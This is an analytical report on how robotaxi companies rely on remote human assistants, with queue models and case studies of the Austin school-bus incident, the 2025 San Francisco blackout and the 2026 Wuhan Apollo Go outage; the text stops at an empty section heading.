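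Waymo could fairly say that most pauses are short and that human drivers hesitate in traffic too. A floor based only on where a car stops would treat a five-second pause in a lane the same as a twenty-minute one. Kröger and Brettin cite an earlier proposal to judge a fallback by how often it happens, how risky the stopping place is and how reliably somebody resolves the stop. That approach may suit robotaxis better. A company could then improve its result by getting help to its cars sooner, even if they stopped as often and in the same places.

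## Remote human help as an operating requirement

How long a stalled robotaxi stays in the road often depends on remote staff. Every large American operator employs such staff to respond to its cars' requests for guidance, but outsiders know little about how often the cars need this help.

### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car sends remote assistance a question about which lane the cones close. The question can only go to an available agent whom Waymo has trained and certified to answer that type of question.

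The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. The simplest reply is to mark the closed lane. The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path for the car to evaluate.

The driving system checks the agent's reply against its own sensor data and can delay or reject it. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Agents answer the average request in "a matter of seconds" and then return to a shared pool to help another car. Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests by themselves before an agent replies, presumably because the traffic moves or the sensors get a better view.

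The Event Response Team, made up of more senior agents, handles collisions, towing and contact with the police. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported that after a Waymo hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

If remote help fails, a roadside crew has to come and drive the car away, unless a police officer or firefighter gets there first. At the Austin shooting in March 2026, the officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car. Switching off the driving system while in contact with Waymo and driving to a nearby parking garage took nearly a minute more, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). That was quick because the officer was already there. A roadside crew has to get through traffic first, which is why some cars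 were stuck for two hours on 4 July.

### Advice and remote driving

Remote assistance, unlike remote driving, is only advice. The J3016 standard, as quoted by Brettin and colleagues, describes remote driving as a person elsewhere doing some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating in real time.

Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox described their methods in letters to Markey.

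| | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual help | Answers, lane choices, proposed paths | Advice, changes of path, short nudges forward or back | Assessment of the scene, proposed paths |
| Remote driving | None | Last resort, at up to 10 mph | None |
| Special tool | Creeping onto a freeway shoulder at 2 mph, never used outside training | Rebooting the car's systems | – |

Tesla says in its letter that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a field crew or a first responder. But a remote driver always sees the scene after a slight delay. If the connection takes 150 milliseconds each way, at least 300 milliseconds pass between an event in front of the car and the arrival of the driver's response, excluding reaction time. A car travels 1.3 metres in that time at 10 mph and 4.7 metres at 35 mph. Tesla lets its staff take control only when the car is stationary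 or nearly so.

Delay matters less when remote staff only give advice, because the driving system keeps control of the vehicle and continues to monitor for obstacles. This is the companies' main reply to their critics. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says an unanswered request for help should not affect a truck's safety, since the truck would pull off the freeway or make another safe manoeuvre.

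That is a reasonable answer about collisions, but it doesn't show that a company could run a service without the helpers. A truck waiting safely beside the freeway isn't delivering anything. Zoox comes closest to acknowledging this in its letter. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and says it will offer fewer robotaxis if necessary, so remote help is in that sense an operating requirement, like charging.

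Remote advice can also lead a car into a place it couldn't have handled alone. Brettin and colleagues imagine a car that asks for guidance at a construction site, follows it halfway through and then loses the connection among workers and barriers, where a fallback designed for ordinary roads may not work. They propose allowing remote help only where the car could still reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

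### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

On 17 February 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent per 43 cars. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* reports that the company had previously kept such numbers confidential. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

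Waymo doesn't seem to have published a newer staffing figure. Its fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles by November, and FutureSearch estimates that it drives 6 million miles a week, up from just over 4 million in February. With 70 agents, there would be one for every 64 cars. Waymo may well have hired more agents, but it also says its cars now send fewer requests per mile.

Human Progress, in a commentary on the February figures, argues that 70 agents could cover 3,000 vehicles only if the cars handled the vast majority of situations alone. It adds that China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but has since loosened the rule.

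The ratio rules out the idea that people secretly drive the cars, since 70 agents working on one car each could attend to only 2.3% of the fleet at once. The ratio is much weaker evidence about how often the cars need help. If an agent can answer one request a minute, 70 agents can answer about 100,000 a day. Waymo's cars drove roughly 570,000 miles a day in February, so the agents could have handled about one request every six miles, though the true rate could be far lower.

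### Seven companies and one missing number

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven companies for that rate in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to give it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

Some companies gave reasons for withholding the figure. Waymo called it a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was "not material" because its cars resolve most of them alone. May Mobility said that companies don't measure help in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. That suggests its cars have become better at driving round such obstacles, but a share can also fall because other kinds of request have grown, so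 it is little evidence of how the total has changed.

Waymo reasonably argues that a count of requests would overstate how much its cars need help, because a car may request context even when it could confidently proceed. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's driving plan. That figure would largely avoid this problem, and Waymo withheld it too.

Cruise disclosed more in 2023, but only after it had taken its driverless cars off the road. That November, the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff had intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise then told CNBC that its cars had requested help about every four to five miles. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex urban areas, and that many sessions ended before a human had looked.

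These figures are consistent. At an average of 10 mph, a session every 4.5 miles means one every 27 minutes, and 3% of that time is about 50 seconds. Cruise's figures can't be compared directly with Waymo's record in California, where Hubbard calculated one remotely assisted stop per 206 miles, because Cruise counted every session, however brief, while California's count leaves out brief stops and any that ended without outside help. Waymo's cars probably need less help than Cruise's did, but the public figures can't show how much less.

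The companies were more willing to disclose the delay on their connections. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. Markey's office treats long delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay makes remote advice dangerous.

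Waymo's figures of 150 and 250 milliseconds cover only the time the data take to travel, which hardly matters when a car is stationary. They leave out the wait for a free agent, which matters much more. Waymo's "matter of seconds" includes the agent's work, but it is an average, so it shows little about the longest waits.

Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and promised a bill with standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, connection delays and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) describes a Washington, DC, bill, revised in November, that would let a city department limit remote operators' hours and set a ratio of operators to cars. A good ratio depends on how often the cars request help and how long each answer takes, so the department would first need the figures the companies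 withheld from Markey.

### Why the dependence is hard to see

When a Waymo car stops, requests help from remote staff and then drives on safely, the event doesn't appear in the crash statistics. If the help prevented a crash, it improved those statistics. Waymo's crash record therefore measures its cars and remote staff together, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributes.

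California's data also leaves out nearly all quick remote help. If an agent answers in ten seconds and the car sets off at once, the stop is too short for the state to count. As remote help gets faster, the data therefore captures less of the cars' reliance on it.

On most days it probably works well, because requests from thousands of cars are predictable in total. California's 161,824 assisted stops in the third quarter of 2026 come to about 73 an hour. If cars stop independently of each other, the number in an average hour follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean:

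$$\sqrt{73} \approx 8.5$$

About 95% of such hours would then bring between 56 and 90 assisted stops, which is within 23% of the average. If the fleet grew enough to have four times as many stops, the range would narrow to within about 12%. Growth makes ordinary demand easier to staff for, and a company can plan for busy evenings too. Waymo says it decides how many agents it needs using request rates by city and time of day, and forecasts of trips and mileage.

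Planning remote staff from a normal week's forecast fails when one event makes many cars request help at once, as the San Francisco power cut did in December 2025. A year of good service is weak evidence that there would be enough staff for such an evening.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Human help can also introduce a mistake. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo came to a school bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"

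An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and another passed it after the Waymo. Nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

An unclear image or carelessness would explain the agent's error better than either possibility Markey's office raises. The first is that the agent had no American driving licence, which seems unlikely because the agent was in Michigan. The second is that a slow connection delivered outdated information, which also seems unlikely because the stop arms stayed out, and an image a fraction of a second old would still have shown them.

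All seven companies say their systems would ignore dangerous guidance, but this car followed it. The safeguard works when advice conflicts with something the car has clearly detected, such as a cyclist in the proposed path. In this case, the car had requested help because its reading of the signals was uncertain, so it may have had no firm conclusion that conflicted with the agent's answer.

A system could still combine the two opinions. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and agents answer this kind of question correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

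$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 8.3\%$$

In the earlier example of Chow's rule, the car should stop whenever the chance of an error is above 0.1%. An 8.3% chance is far above that, and an error beside a school bus could kill a child, so the car should stay put and ask again. A second agent who independently said "No" would bring the chance down to about 0.09%. But two agents looking at the same poor image may well make the same mistake, so the second answer may reduce the chance much less. Asking again also takes up another agent's time.

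### Asking an expert who has a queue

Computer scientists study this kind of choice as *learning to defer*, in which a system must choose when to rely on its own answer and when to pass the case to a human expert. In the simplest versions, every request for help carries the same penalty. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue, so each request can delay the ones behind it.

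In their model, a language model answers a stream of questions and attaches a confidence level to each answer. The system then either accepts the answer or sends the question to the experts. Suppose the experts clear one question per round, and each waiting question costs one unit per round. Clearing a backlog of $b$ questions then costs

$$b + (b-1) + \dots + 1 = \frac{b(b+1)}{2}$$

A backlog of 10 costs 55 units and a backlog of 20 costs 210, so doubling the queue almost quadruples the cost.

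The penalty for asking the expert another question grows with the queue. It is 11 units when ten questions are already waiting and 21 when twenty are. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 100 units and the model is right 85% of the time, so the average penalty for relying on it is 15. Ignoring the expert's fee and any later arrivals, the system should ask when ten questions are waiting and use the model's answer when twenty are. Saketos and colleagues show that the best policy always has this form, with a threshold for the model's reliability that depends on the backlog and the time remaining.

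Under such a rule, a robotaxi that is fairly sure how to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out might go ahead without confirmation when the queue for remote help is long, while one beside a school bus would still wait for an answer. The company would have to keep sending every car the current length of the queue.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) examines which cases should get the limited human time. Its method gives each task to the worker, human or machine, with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a penalty for using that worker's capacity. If humans can take only a tenth of the tasks, they should take the tenth where their expected accuracy most exceeds the machine's.

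Remote agents help most when they are much more accurate than the car, which isn't always when the car is least confident. Suppose a car judges a foggy scene correctly 60% of the time, and an agent looking at the same foggy video is right 65% of the time. At a hand-painted detour sign, the car is right 80% of the time and the agent 99%. The agent should handle the sign, even though the car is more confident about it than about the fog. If a company sent its agents the cases its cars were least confident about, the agents would spend their time on foggy scenes, where they improve accuracy by 5 percentage points instead of 19.

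Saketos and colleagues' model assumes that the experts are always right, which matters for cars because remote agents can make mistakes, as the one in Austin did. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) is more realistic because it lets human performance vary with how much work a person has already done. That could matter in practice, since Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

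The system also gets feedback on whether the model was right only when it requests help. If the model becomes overconfident about some type of question, the system stops requesting help with it and never gets the answers that would correct the model. To guard against this, Saketos and colleagues' method rates the model as less reliable than its record suggests until enough answers have come in. Robotaxi companies have other ways to find mistakes, such as reviewing recordings, but a car that confidently misreads a closure gets no correction from remote assistance at the time.

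Saketos and colleagues also compared their method with one that ignores the queue, using 50,000 medical exam questions. Accounting for the queue brought no benefit when the experts always finished one question before the next arrived. When the experts were slower, questions piled up, and accounting for the queue became essential for keeping costs low. A company that tested the two methods only on quiet days would find no reason to prefer either.

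## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars sent remote assistance more requests than it could answer promptly, and some cars waited for replies in the middle of intersections. Outsiders know more about this mass stall than about most because California's regulator asked Waymo for an account and the city filed its own.

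### From noon to nightfall

According to Waymo's filing to the CPUC, the first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and the company's cars had no notable trouble for several hours. They treated dark signals as four-way stops, sometimes after a confirmation request. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their normal number and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

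The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency runs the city's streets and its Muni buses and trams, and it also wrote on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments. The table combines the two filings.

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
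| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 3 pm | City dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests surge | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a Waymo blocking fire crews on Grant Avenue | SFMTA |
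| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6–8 pm | Reports of stuck robotaxis to the city reach their peak | SFMTA |

The ambulance was heading for a spot near Natoma and 7th Streets. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 pm to ask Waymo to move the car, and again at 5:55 pm to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance got there 40 minutes late. The filing doesn't describe the patient's condition.

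The city twice messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area around Grant Avenue, at 5:32 and 5:37 pm. A Waymo nevertheless blocked the street completely, and a fire crew on its way to a burning building could not get past. At 5:53 pm, 21 minutes after the first message, the dispatcher was still on hold.

### What the numbers count

According to Waymo, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and they logged 1,593 stoppage events there. These events fall in California's longer category, which covers stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve it.

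The 1,593 events average about 1.9 for each robotaxi in the area. Some cars must have stopped more than once, and others may not have had a long stop at all. SFCTA's summary of a city hearing on the blackout confuses events with cars when it describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

Not every event happened at a dark signal. Waymo says that, besides ordinary queues, some may have come from other people's erratic driving or from congestion caused by the power cut. SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals, and these include cars that had parked out of the way of traffic.

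According to Waymo's blog post from that week, its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday. Even if each of the 1,593 stops delayed a different crossing, about 5,400 crossings, or 77%, went ahead without a two-minute stop for help. The true share was probably higher, since some stops had nothing to do with dark signals. But many cars could have waited 90 seconds for an answer without appearing in the count, and a car stopped in a junction for that long can hold up a lot of traffic.

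If every event had lasted only the minimum two minutes, the stops would add up to 53 hours. Nobody outside Waymo and its regulators knows how much longer the stops lasted. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with robotaxis, lists other missing figures in its filing: how many confirmation requests the cars sent, how long the answers took, and how many cars were stuck at dark junctions.

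Waymo at first refused to disclose even the number of stops. In the transcript of CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), held on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer calls the number a trade secret because someone could combine it with a map of the traffic signals that had lost power to work out how heavily Waymo uses its fleet. The judge asked whether the number alone was also confidential, and the lawyer said it was. Waymo disclosed it three weeks later.

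### What the city recorded

SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter mentioned more than one car, and a fifth mentioned emergency services. In seven of the reports, a stuck Waymo was blocking a Muni vehicle, and one of those Muni vehicles was delayed by 41 minutes.

These 42 reports are consistent with Waymo's 1,593 events, because the city learned of an incident only if somebody reported it. SFMTA believes it missed many because its staff were busy. Emergency dispatchers received 3,978 calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785, and most were unrelated to robotaxis. The fire department's calls rose by 58%.

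Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes. At the hearing on 2 March, according to The Voice of San Francisco, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the wait with the 30-second response that state law requires.

The city and Waymo disagree on several points:

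- **The afternoon.** Waymo reports no notable trouble in the first hours. But firefighters had to move one of its cars at about 2:20 pm, and the hotline calls began at roughly 3 pm.
- **Cars that first responders moved.** Waymo knows of two. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, and thinks the real number is much higher.
- **Effect on emergency crews.** In January, Waymo's lawyer described the stops in front of emergency vehicles as short. Five weeks later, the city reported the 40-minute ambulance delay.
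- **Coordination.** A Waymo spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "closely coordinated" with city officials throughout the outage. At the hearing, Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, called its delay in communicating with the city unacceptable.

Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo explain the suspension differently. Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to come off the road immediately, and that Waymo complied, Axios reported at the time. Waymo's filing attributes the suspension to conditions on the streets and doesn't mention the call. At the hearing, Waymo said the power company's estimates of when service would return had been too optimistic. These accounts could all be true, but the mayor's suggests that Waymo was slow to recognise how bad things had become.

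The city's evidence is stronger on most of these points because it consists of timestamped dispatch records. But SFMTA acknowledges that it can't tell from those records how much of the delay on the streets came from robotaxis and how much from the power cut.

### How a few questions become a long queue

A simple model, the finite-source queue, shows how a system can work all afternoon and then fail within an hour. Engineers use it for a fixed number of machines that share a few repairers. Here the machines are cars and the repairers are remote agents.

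Suppose $N$ cars share $c$ agents. After getting an answer, a car drives for an average of $Z$ seconds before it needs another, and each answer takes an agent $s$ seconds. Let $R$ be the response time, from the moment a car asks until it has its answer. Each car then sends one request every $Z+R$ seconds, so the whole fleet sends $N/(Z+R)$ requests a second. If all the agents are constantly busy, they answer $c/s$ requests a second. Once the queue has settled, the two rates are equal:

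$$\frac{N}{Z+R} = \frac{c}{s} \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \frac{Ns}{c} - Z$$

Take 800 cars that each ask a question every four minutes of driving, and answers that take 30 seconds. With 70 agents,

$$R = \frac{800 \times 30}{70} - 240 \approx 103 \text{ seconds}$$

Halving the staff to 35 agents makes the cars wait more than four times as long for a response, about 446 seconds (nearly seven and a half minutes).

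These inputs are illustrative. Waymo hasn't published how often its cars requested help or how long each answer took. The 829 cars may not all have been in the area at the same time. Waymo first gave a staffing figure two months after the blackout, when it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide. Those agents also served other cities, which is the reason for trying 35 agents.

The formula applies only when every agent is busy. If requests are rare, some agents are always free, and the response time is the 30 seconds it takes to answer.

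| Driving time between a car's requests | Agents needed to avoid a queue | Response time with 70 agents | Response time with 35 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 39 | 30 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 4 minutes | 89 | 103 seconds | 446 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 160 | 223 seconds | 566 seconds |

At one request an hour, only about seven agents are busy on average, so there is no queue. The company could lose half its staff without any car waiting longer. Close to the limit, real waits would be somewhat longer than the table shows, because requests arrive unevenly.

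With 70 agents, the limit is one request per car every 313 seconds of driving. If the interval falls to 240 seconds, each car sends requests only slightly more often, but the response time more than triples. So a small change could have caused the breakdown at about 5 pm. Waymo's filing doesn't explain why requests surged then. Traffic may have got worse, or more signals may have gone dark. The sun also sets at about 5 pm in San Francisco in late December, and a dark signal may be harder to recognise at night.

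The queue can't grow forever, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new questions. In the example with 70 agents, the queue settles when 240 of the 800 cars are stopped in the street, including those whose questions an agent is answering. With 35 agents, it settles when 520 cars are stopped.

The average wait of 103 seconds is also shorter than California's two-minute threshold. If every car waited exactly 103 seconds and then drove off, 240 cars would be stopped at any moment, but the state would count no stoppage events above that threshold.

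### Robotaxis stuck behind robotaxis

The formula treats the cars as independent, but on a street they block one another. Smith, the law professor, noticed this in pictures of the blackout. The taxi drivers' filing includes a photograph of at least ten Waymos lined up on Broadway, near a junction with a stop sign and no traffic light. Mark Gruberg, who wrote the filing, says congestion alone doesn't explain how so many ended up on one street.

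Suppose ten cars stand in a line and each has sent a question. One agent answers them in random order, at 30 seconds each. The front car waits 165 seconds on average for its answer, and the cars behind can't use their answers until it moves. If the agent answers the front car first, that car can leave after 30 seconds. The total work is the same, but this order requires knowing which car is at the front.

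Smith suspected that the industry has poor systems for sorting requests when there are too many, and that this could cause far longer delays than the shortage of agents alone. Smith also speculated that the power cut might have taken down the wireless network, leaving the cars unable to receive help, or that the cars might have rejected everything the agents suggested.

Waymo cites a backlog of requests, which fits an overload much better than a lost connection. SFCTA reports that the company has since created a system for prioritising operational problems. This suggests that Smith was at least partly right, and that Waymo's earlier way of sorting problems wasn't good enough for the blackout.

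### What was new about the blackout

The cars already had a rule for dark traffic signals and followed it in thousands of cases. Waymo hadn't planned for so many cars to be uncertain at the same time, so the blackout is mainly an example of fleet-wide load.

Tesla (2026) told the commission that its own ride-hailing cars in the city completed every trip that day. Tesla competes with Waymo and its cars had human drivers, so this isn't evidence that its software would have done better alone, but it does suggest that people could get through the dark junctions. A Waymo waiting at an otherwise passable junction was stuck because of its own procedure.

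Waymo's lawyer told the commission that the company had set up its confirmation checks early in its deployment and had deliberately made the cars inclined to ask for confirmation. The checks had worked in smaller outages. In the queue example, 70 agents can serve up to 630 cars without a backlog, so the same rule in the same blackout would have caused no trouble with 600 cars but a serious queue with 800. A growing fleet would therefore have eventually exceeded this limit even if its software had never changed.

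The learned parts of the system may still have contributed. Waymo claims that its cars confidently recognise inactive signals "in most contexts", which implies that in some they don't. Police officers were also directing traffic at some junctions, and a dark signal with an officer underneath it is harder for a car to handle than a dark signal alone. Some of the 1,593 stops may have started with an unfamiliar scene, but Waymo would have to sort them by cause to find out.

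Waymo called the evening a "novel challenge". SFMTA rejects that as an excuse. It argues that everyone knows power cuts, earthquakes and other disasters will happen, whatever companies call them, and that San Francisco has been planning for another earthquake for years. Smith likewise calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable.

Koopman told Fortune that the stalls were an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't cope with so many robotaxis needing help at once. He didn't think the cars' software had failed. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

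Waymo has a fair explanation for the timing. Cooper told the hearing that the company's protocol is to get riders to their destinations, so it didn't immediately cancel trips in progress. Ordering every car to stop at the first dark signal would have stranded passengers, perhaps for an outage of only 20 minutes. Even after service is suspended, the cars still have to drive to a depot or a parking space, often through more dark junctions, which may be one reason reports to the city peaked after 5:55 pm.

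But Waymo could have taken only part of the fleet off the road. In the example with 70 agents, removing 170 of the 800 cars would end the queue. With 35 agents, the company would have to remove 485. The best time to do this is before the queue forms, while the cars can still get quick answers on their way out. By 3 pm, Waymo knew the power was out at its own facilities and had already started returning some cars.

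The city and Koopman seem to be right that Waymo could have foreseen the problem. A blackout on this scale may well have been new to Waymo's fleet, but the company had seen smaller ones. It also knew how many cars and agents it had and how often a car sent a confirmation request at a dark signal, so it could have estimated the queue of requests in advance. Smith, in work with Matt Wansley, had also called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants.

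The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025. While the city's emergency operations centre was active, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### The repairs

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two changes to address the queue. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which reduces requests from the cars there. At the hearing, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at a dark signal, Wang reported.

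The alert lets Waymo reduce $N$, the number of cars on the road, before the wait gets long. The blackout marker increases $Z$, the time between requests. If cars in the example sent requests only a fifth as often, about 20 agents could answer them without a queue.

Adding agents would also help. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Mahmood wanted Waymo to be able to call on a much larger workforce in emergencies, but SFCTA says the company wouldn't tell the supervisors when its capacity would increase. Waymo has given its hotline staff more training. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Cooper also promised to keep a line of communication open throughout large events.

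The blackout marker has its own risk. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks because a car might enter a dark junction when it shouldn't. Suppose that in one evening the cars would send 1,000 confirmation requests and, without answers, would make ten wrong crossings. If agents catch nine of those mistakes, one wrong crossing remains, compared with all ten if the cars stop sending requests.

Waymo could avoid most of this increase by having its cars ask only about the crossings they are least sure of. If the 200 least certain crossings would account for eight of the ten mistakes, the agents would prevent about seven mistakes with a fifth of the work. This works only if the cars' uncertainty predicts their mistakes well, and in unfamiliar scenes it often doesn't.

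Jain's description suggests that the marker simply makes every car in the region more decisive. That makes sense at an ordinary dark junction but is riskier where an officer is directing traffic, which is common in a blackout. Waymo's recall of November 2026 concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, though nobody has shown a connection between that defect and the blackout update.

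Some cars may also have been too decisive that night. The Taxi Workers Alliance cites witness reports of Waymos driving through dark junctions without stopping and narrowly missing other cars. These reports are weak evidence because they come second-hand from a news site and an online forum, through a competitor. If they are accurate, those cars made their mistakes while the old, more cautious rule was still in force.

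Fewer stoppage events at the next blackout would be good evidence that Waymo had fixed the queue, but not that its cars were crossing dark junctions safely, because the count leaves out cars that wrongly drive on. To check safety, regulators would need to know how often the cars stopped fully and gave way correctly at dark signals. Waymo reported 7,000 successful crossings without defining "successful".

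### Who decides when the cars leave the road

The city wants the state to require emergency plans from every robotaxi company, with stricter rules for larger fleets. Companies would consult local agencies, rehearse the plans with them and disclose where their cars had stopped and for how long.

Waymo opposes uniform rules. In its reply, reproduced in SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), part of the union's case against the company, Waymo argues that emergencies need flexibility and that the operator should have the final decision about its cars. Waymo is well placed to decide how to clear its cars, since it knows where they are and which ones have passengers, but it is less able to judge when they have become a problem for the city because it doesn't run the ambulances. On 20 December, callers with that information were kept waiting on Waymo's hotline.

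Waymo has since become quicker to withdraw its cars when disruption is forecast. It paused its whole San Francisco service at 4 am on 23 November 2026, ahead of storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). Its cars had held up traffic during flooding the week before.

That approach doesn't work for an earthquake, which would catch the cars wherever they were, possibly with the mobile network down. Firefighters could still move today's Waymos by hand, because the cars have a steering wheel and pedals. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) warns that some newer robotaxis have no controls for a human driver, so police and firefighters would need a tow truck to move them.

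## Fleet-wide stops with a single technical cause

The San Francisco blackout overloaded a help service that was otherwise working. In Wuhan, China, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026, apparently because of a failure in Baidu's own system.

### A Tuesday evening in Wuhan

Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars stopped at junctions and on elevated highways with their hazard lights blinking. Some were in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides.

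Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic police officer gives the figure of at least 100 stopped cars. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so roughly one in ten stopped. No one has publicly explained why the others didn't. Many may have been parked, or the fault may have affected only cars that used a particular server or software version.

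One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when the car stopped abruptly. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Lu called customer service repeatedly and got no answer, while the app still showed the trip as active. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

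Other passengers had mixed luck getting help. One pressed the SOS button and reached an agent in well under half a minute, according to the Chinese newspaper Consumer Daily. The car's screen had listed the cause as an abnormality in the driving system, but the agent called it a network fault. Another passenger pressed the button several times, was cut off each time, and needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, the news site ifeng reports. A third got out with the help of passing traffic police and still paid the full fare, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

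Police reported no injuries, but there were collisions. Wang mentions online videos of robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind, and a July commentary on ifeng refers to several such crashes. A driver travelling at 80 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard needs about 75 metres to stop. Some drivers may need longer to react because they don't realise at once that the car ahead is stationary.

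### An investigation without a published result

Early on 1 April, the police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and said they were still investigating. The next day, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised the authorities would publish their findings. By 5 September, according to Consumer Daily, Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed. The Standard's *Autonomous vehicles move closer to wider use in Hong Kong* reports that a Baidu manager at a test ride in Hong Kong declined to say why the company hadn't publicly addressed the incident. No official finding on the cause seems to be public.

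Most commentators blame a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's servers. The July commentary on ifeng states this as fact but gives no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang only that a lost connection was more likely than a driving software failure, because so many cars had stopped at once. The explanations passengers received also fit a lost connection, though an automated message may be generic and a customer service agent may be guessing.

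A general failure of the mobile phone network is unlikely, since passengers phoned the police and one reached an agent through the car's SOS button. A fault in Baidu's servers, or in the software that connects the cars to them, fits these reports better. A flawed update to many cars could also have stopped them. The police's phrase "system failure" could describe any of these causes.

### China's pause on new permits

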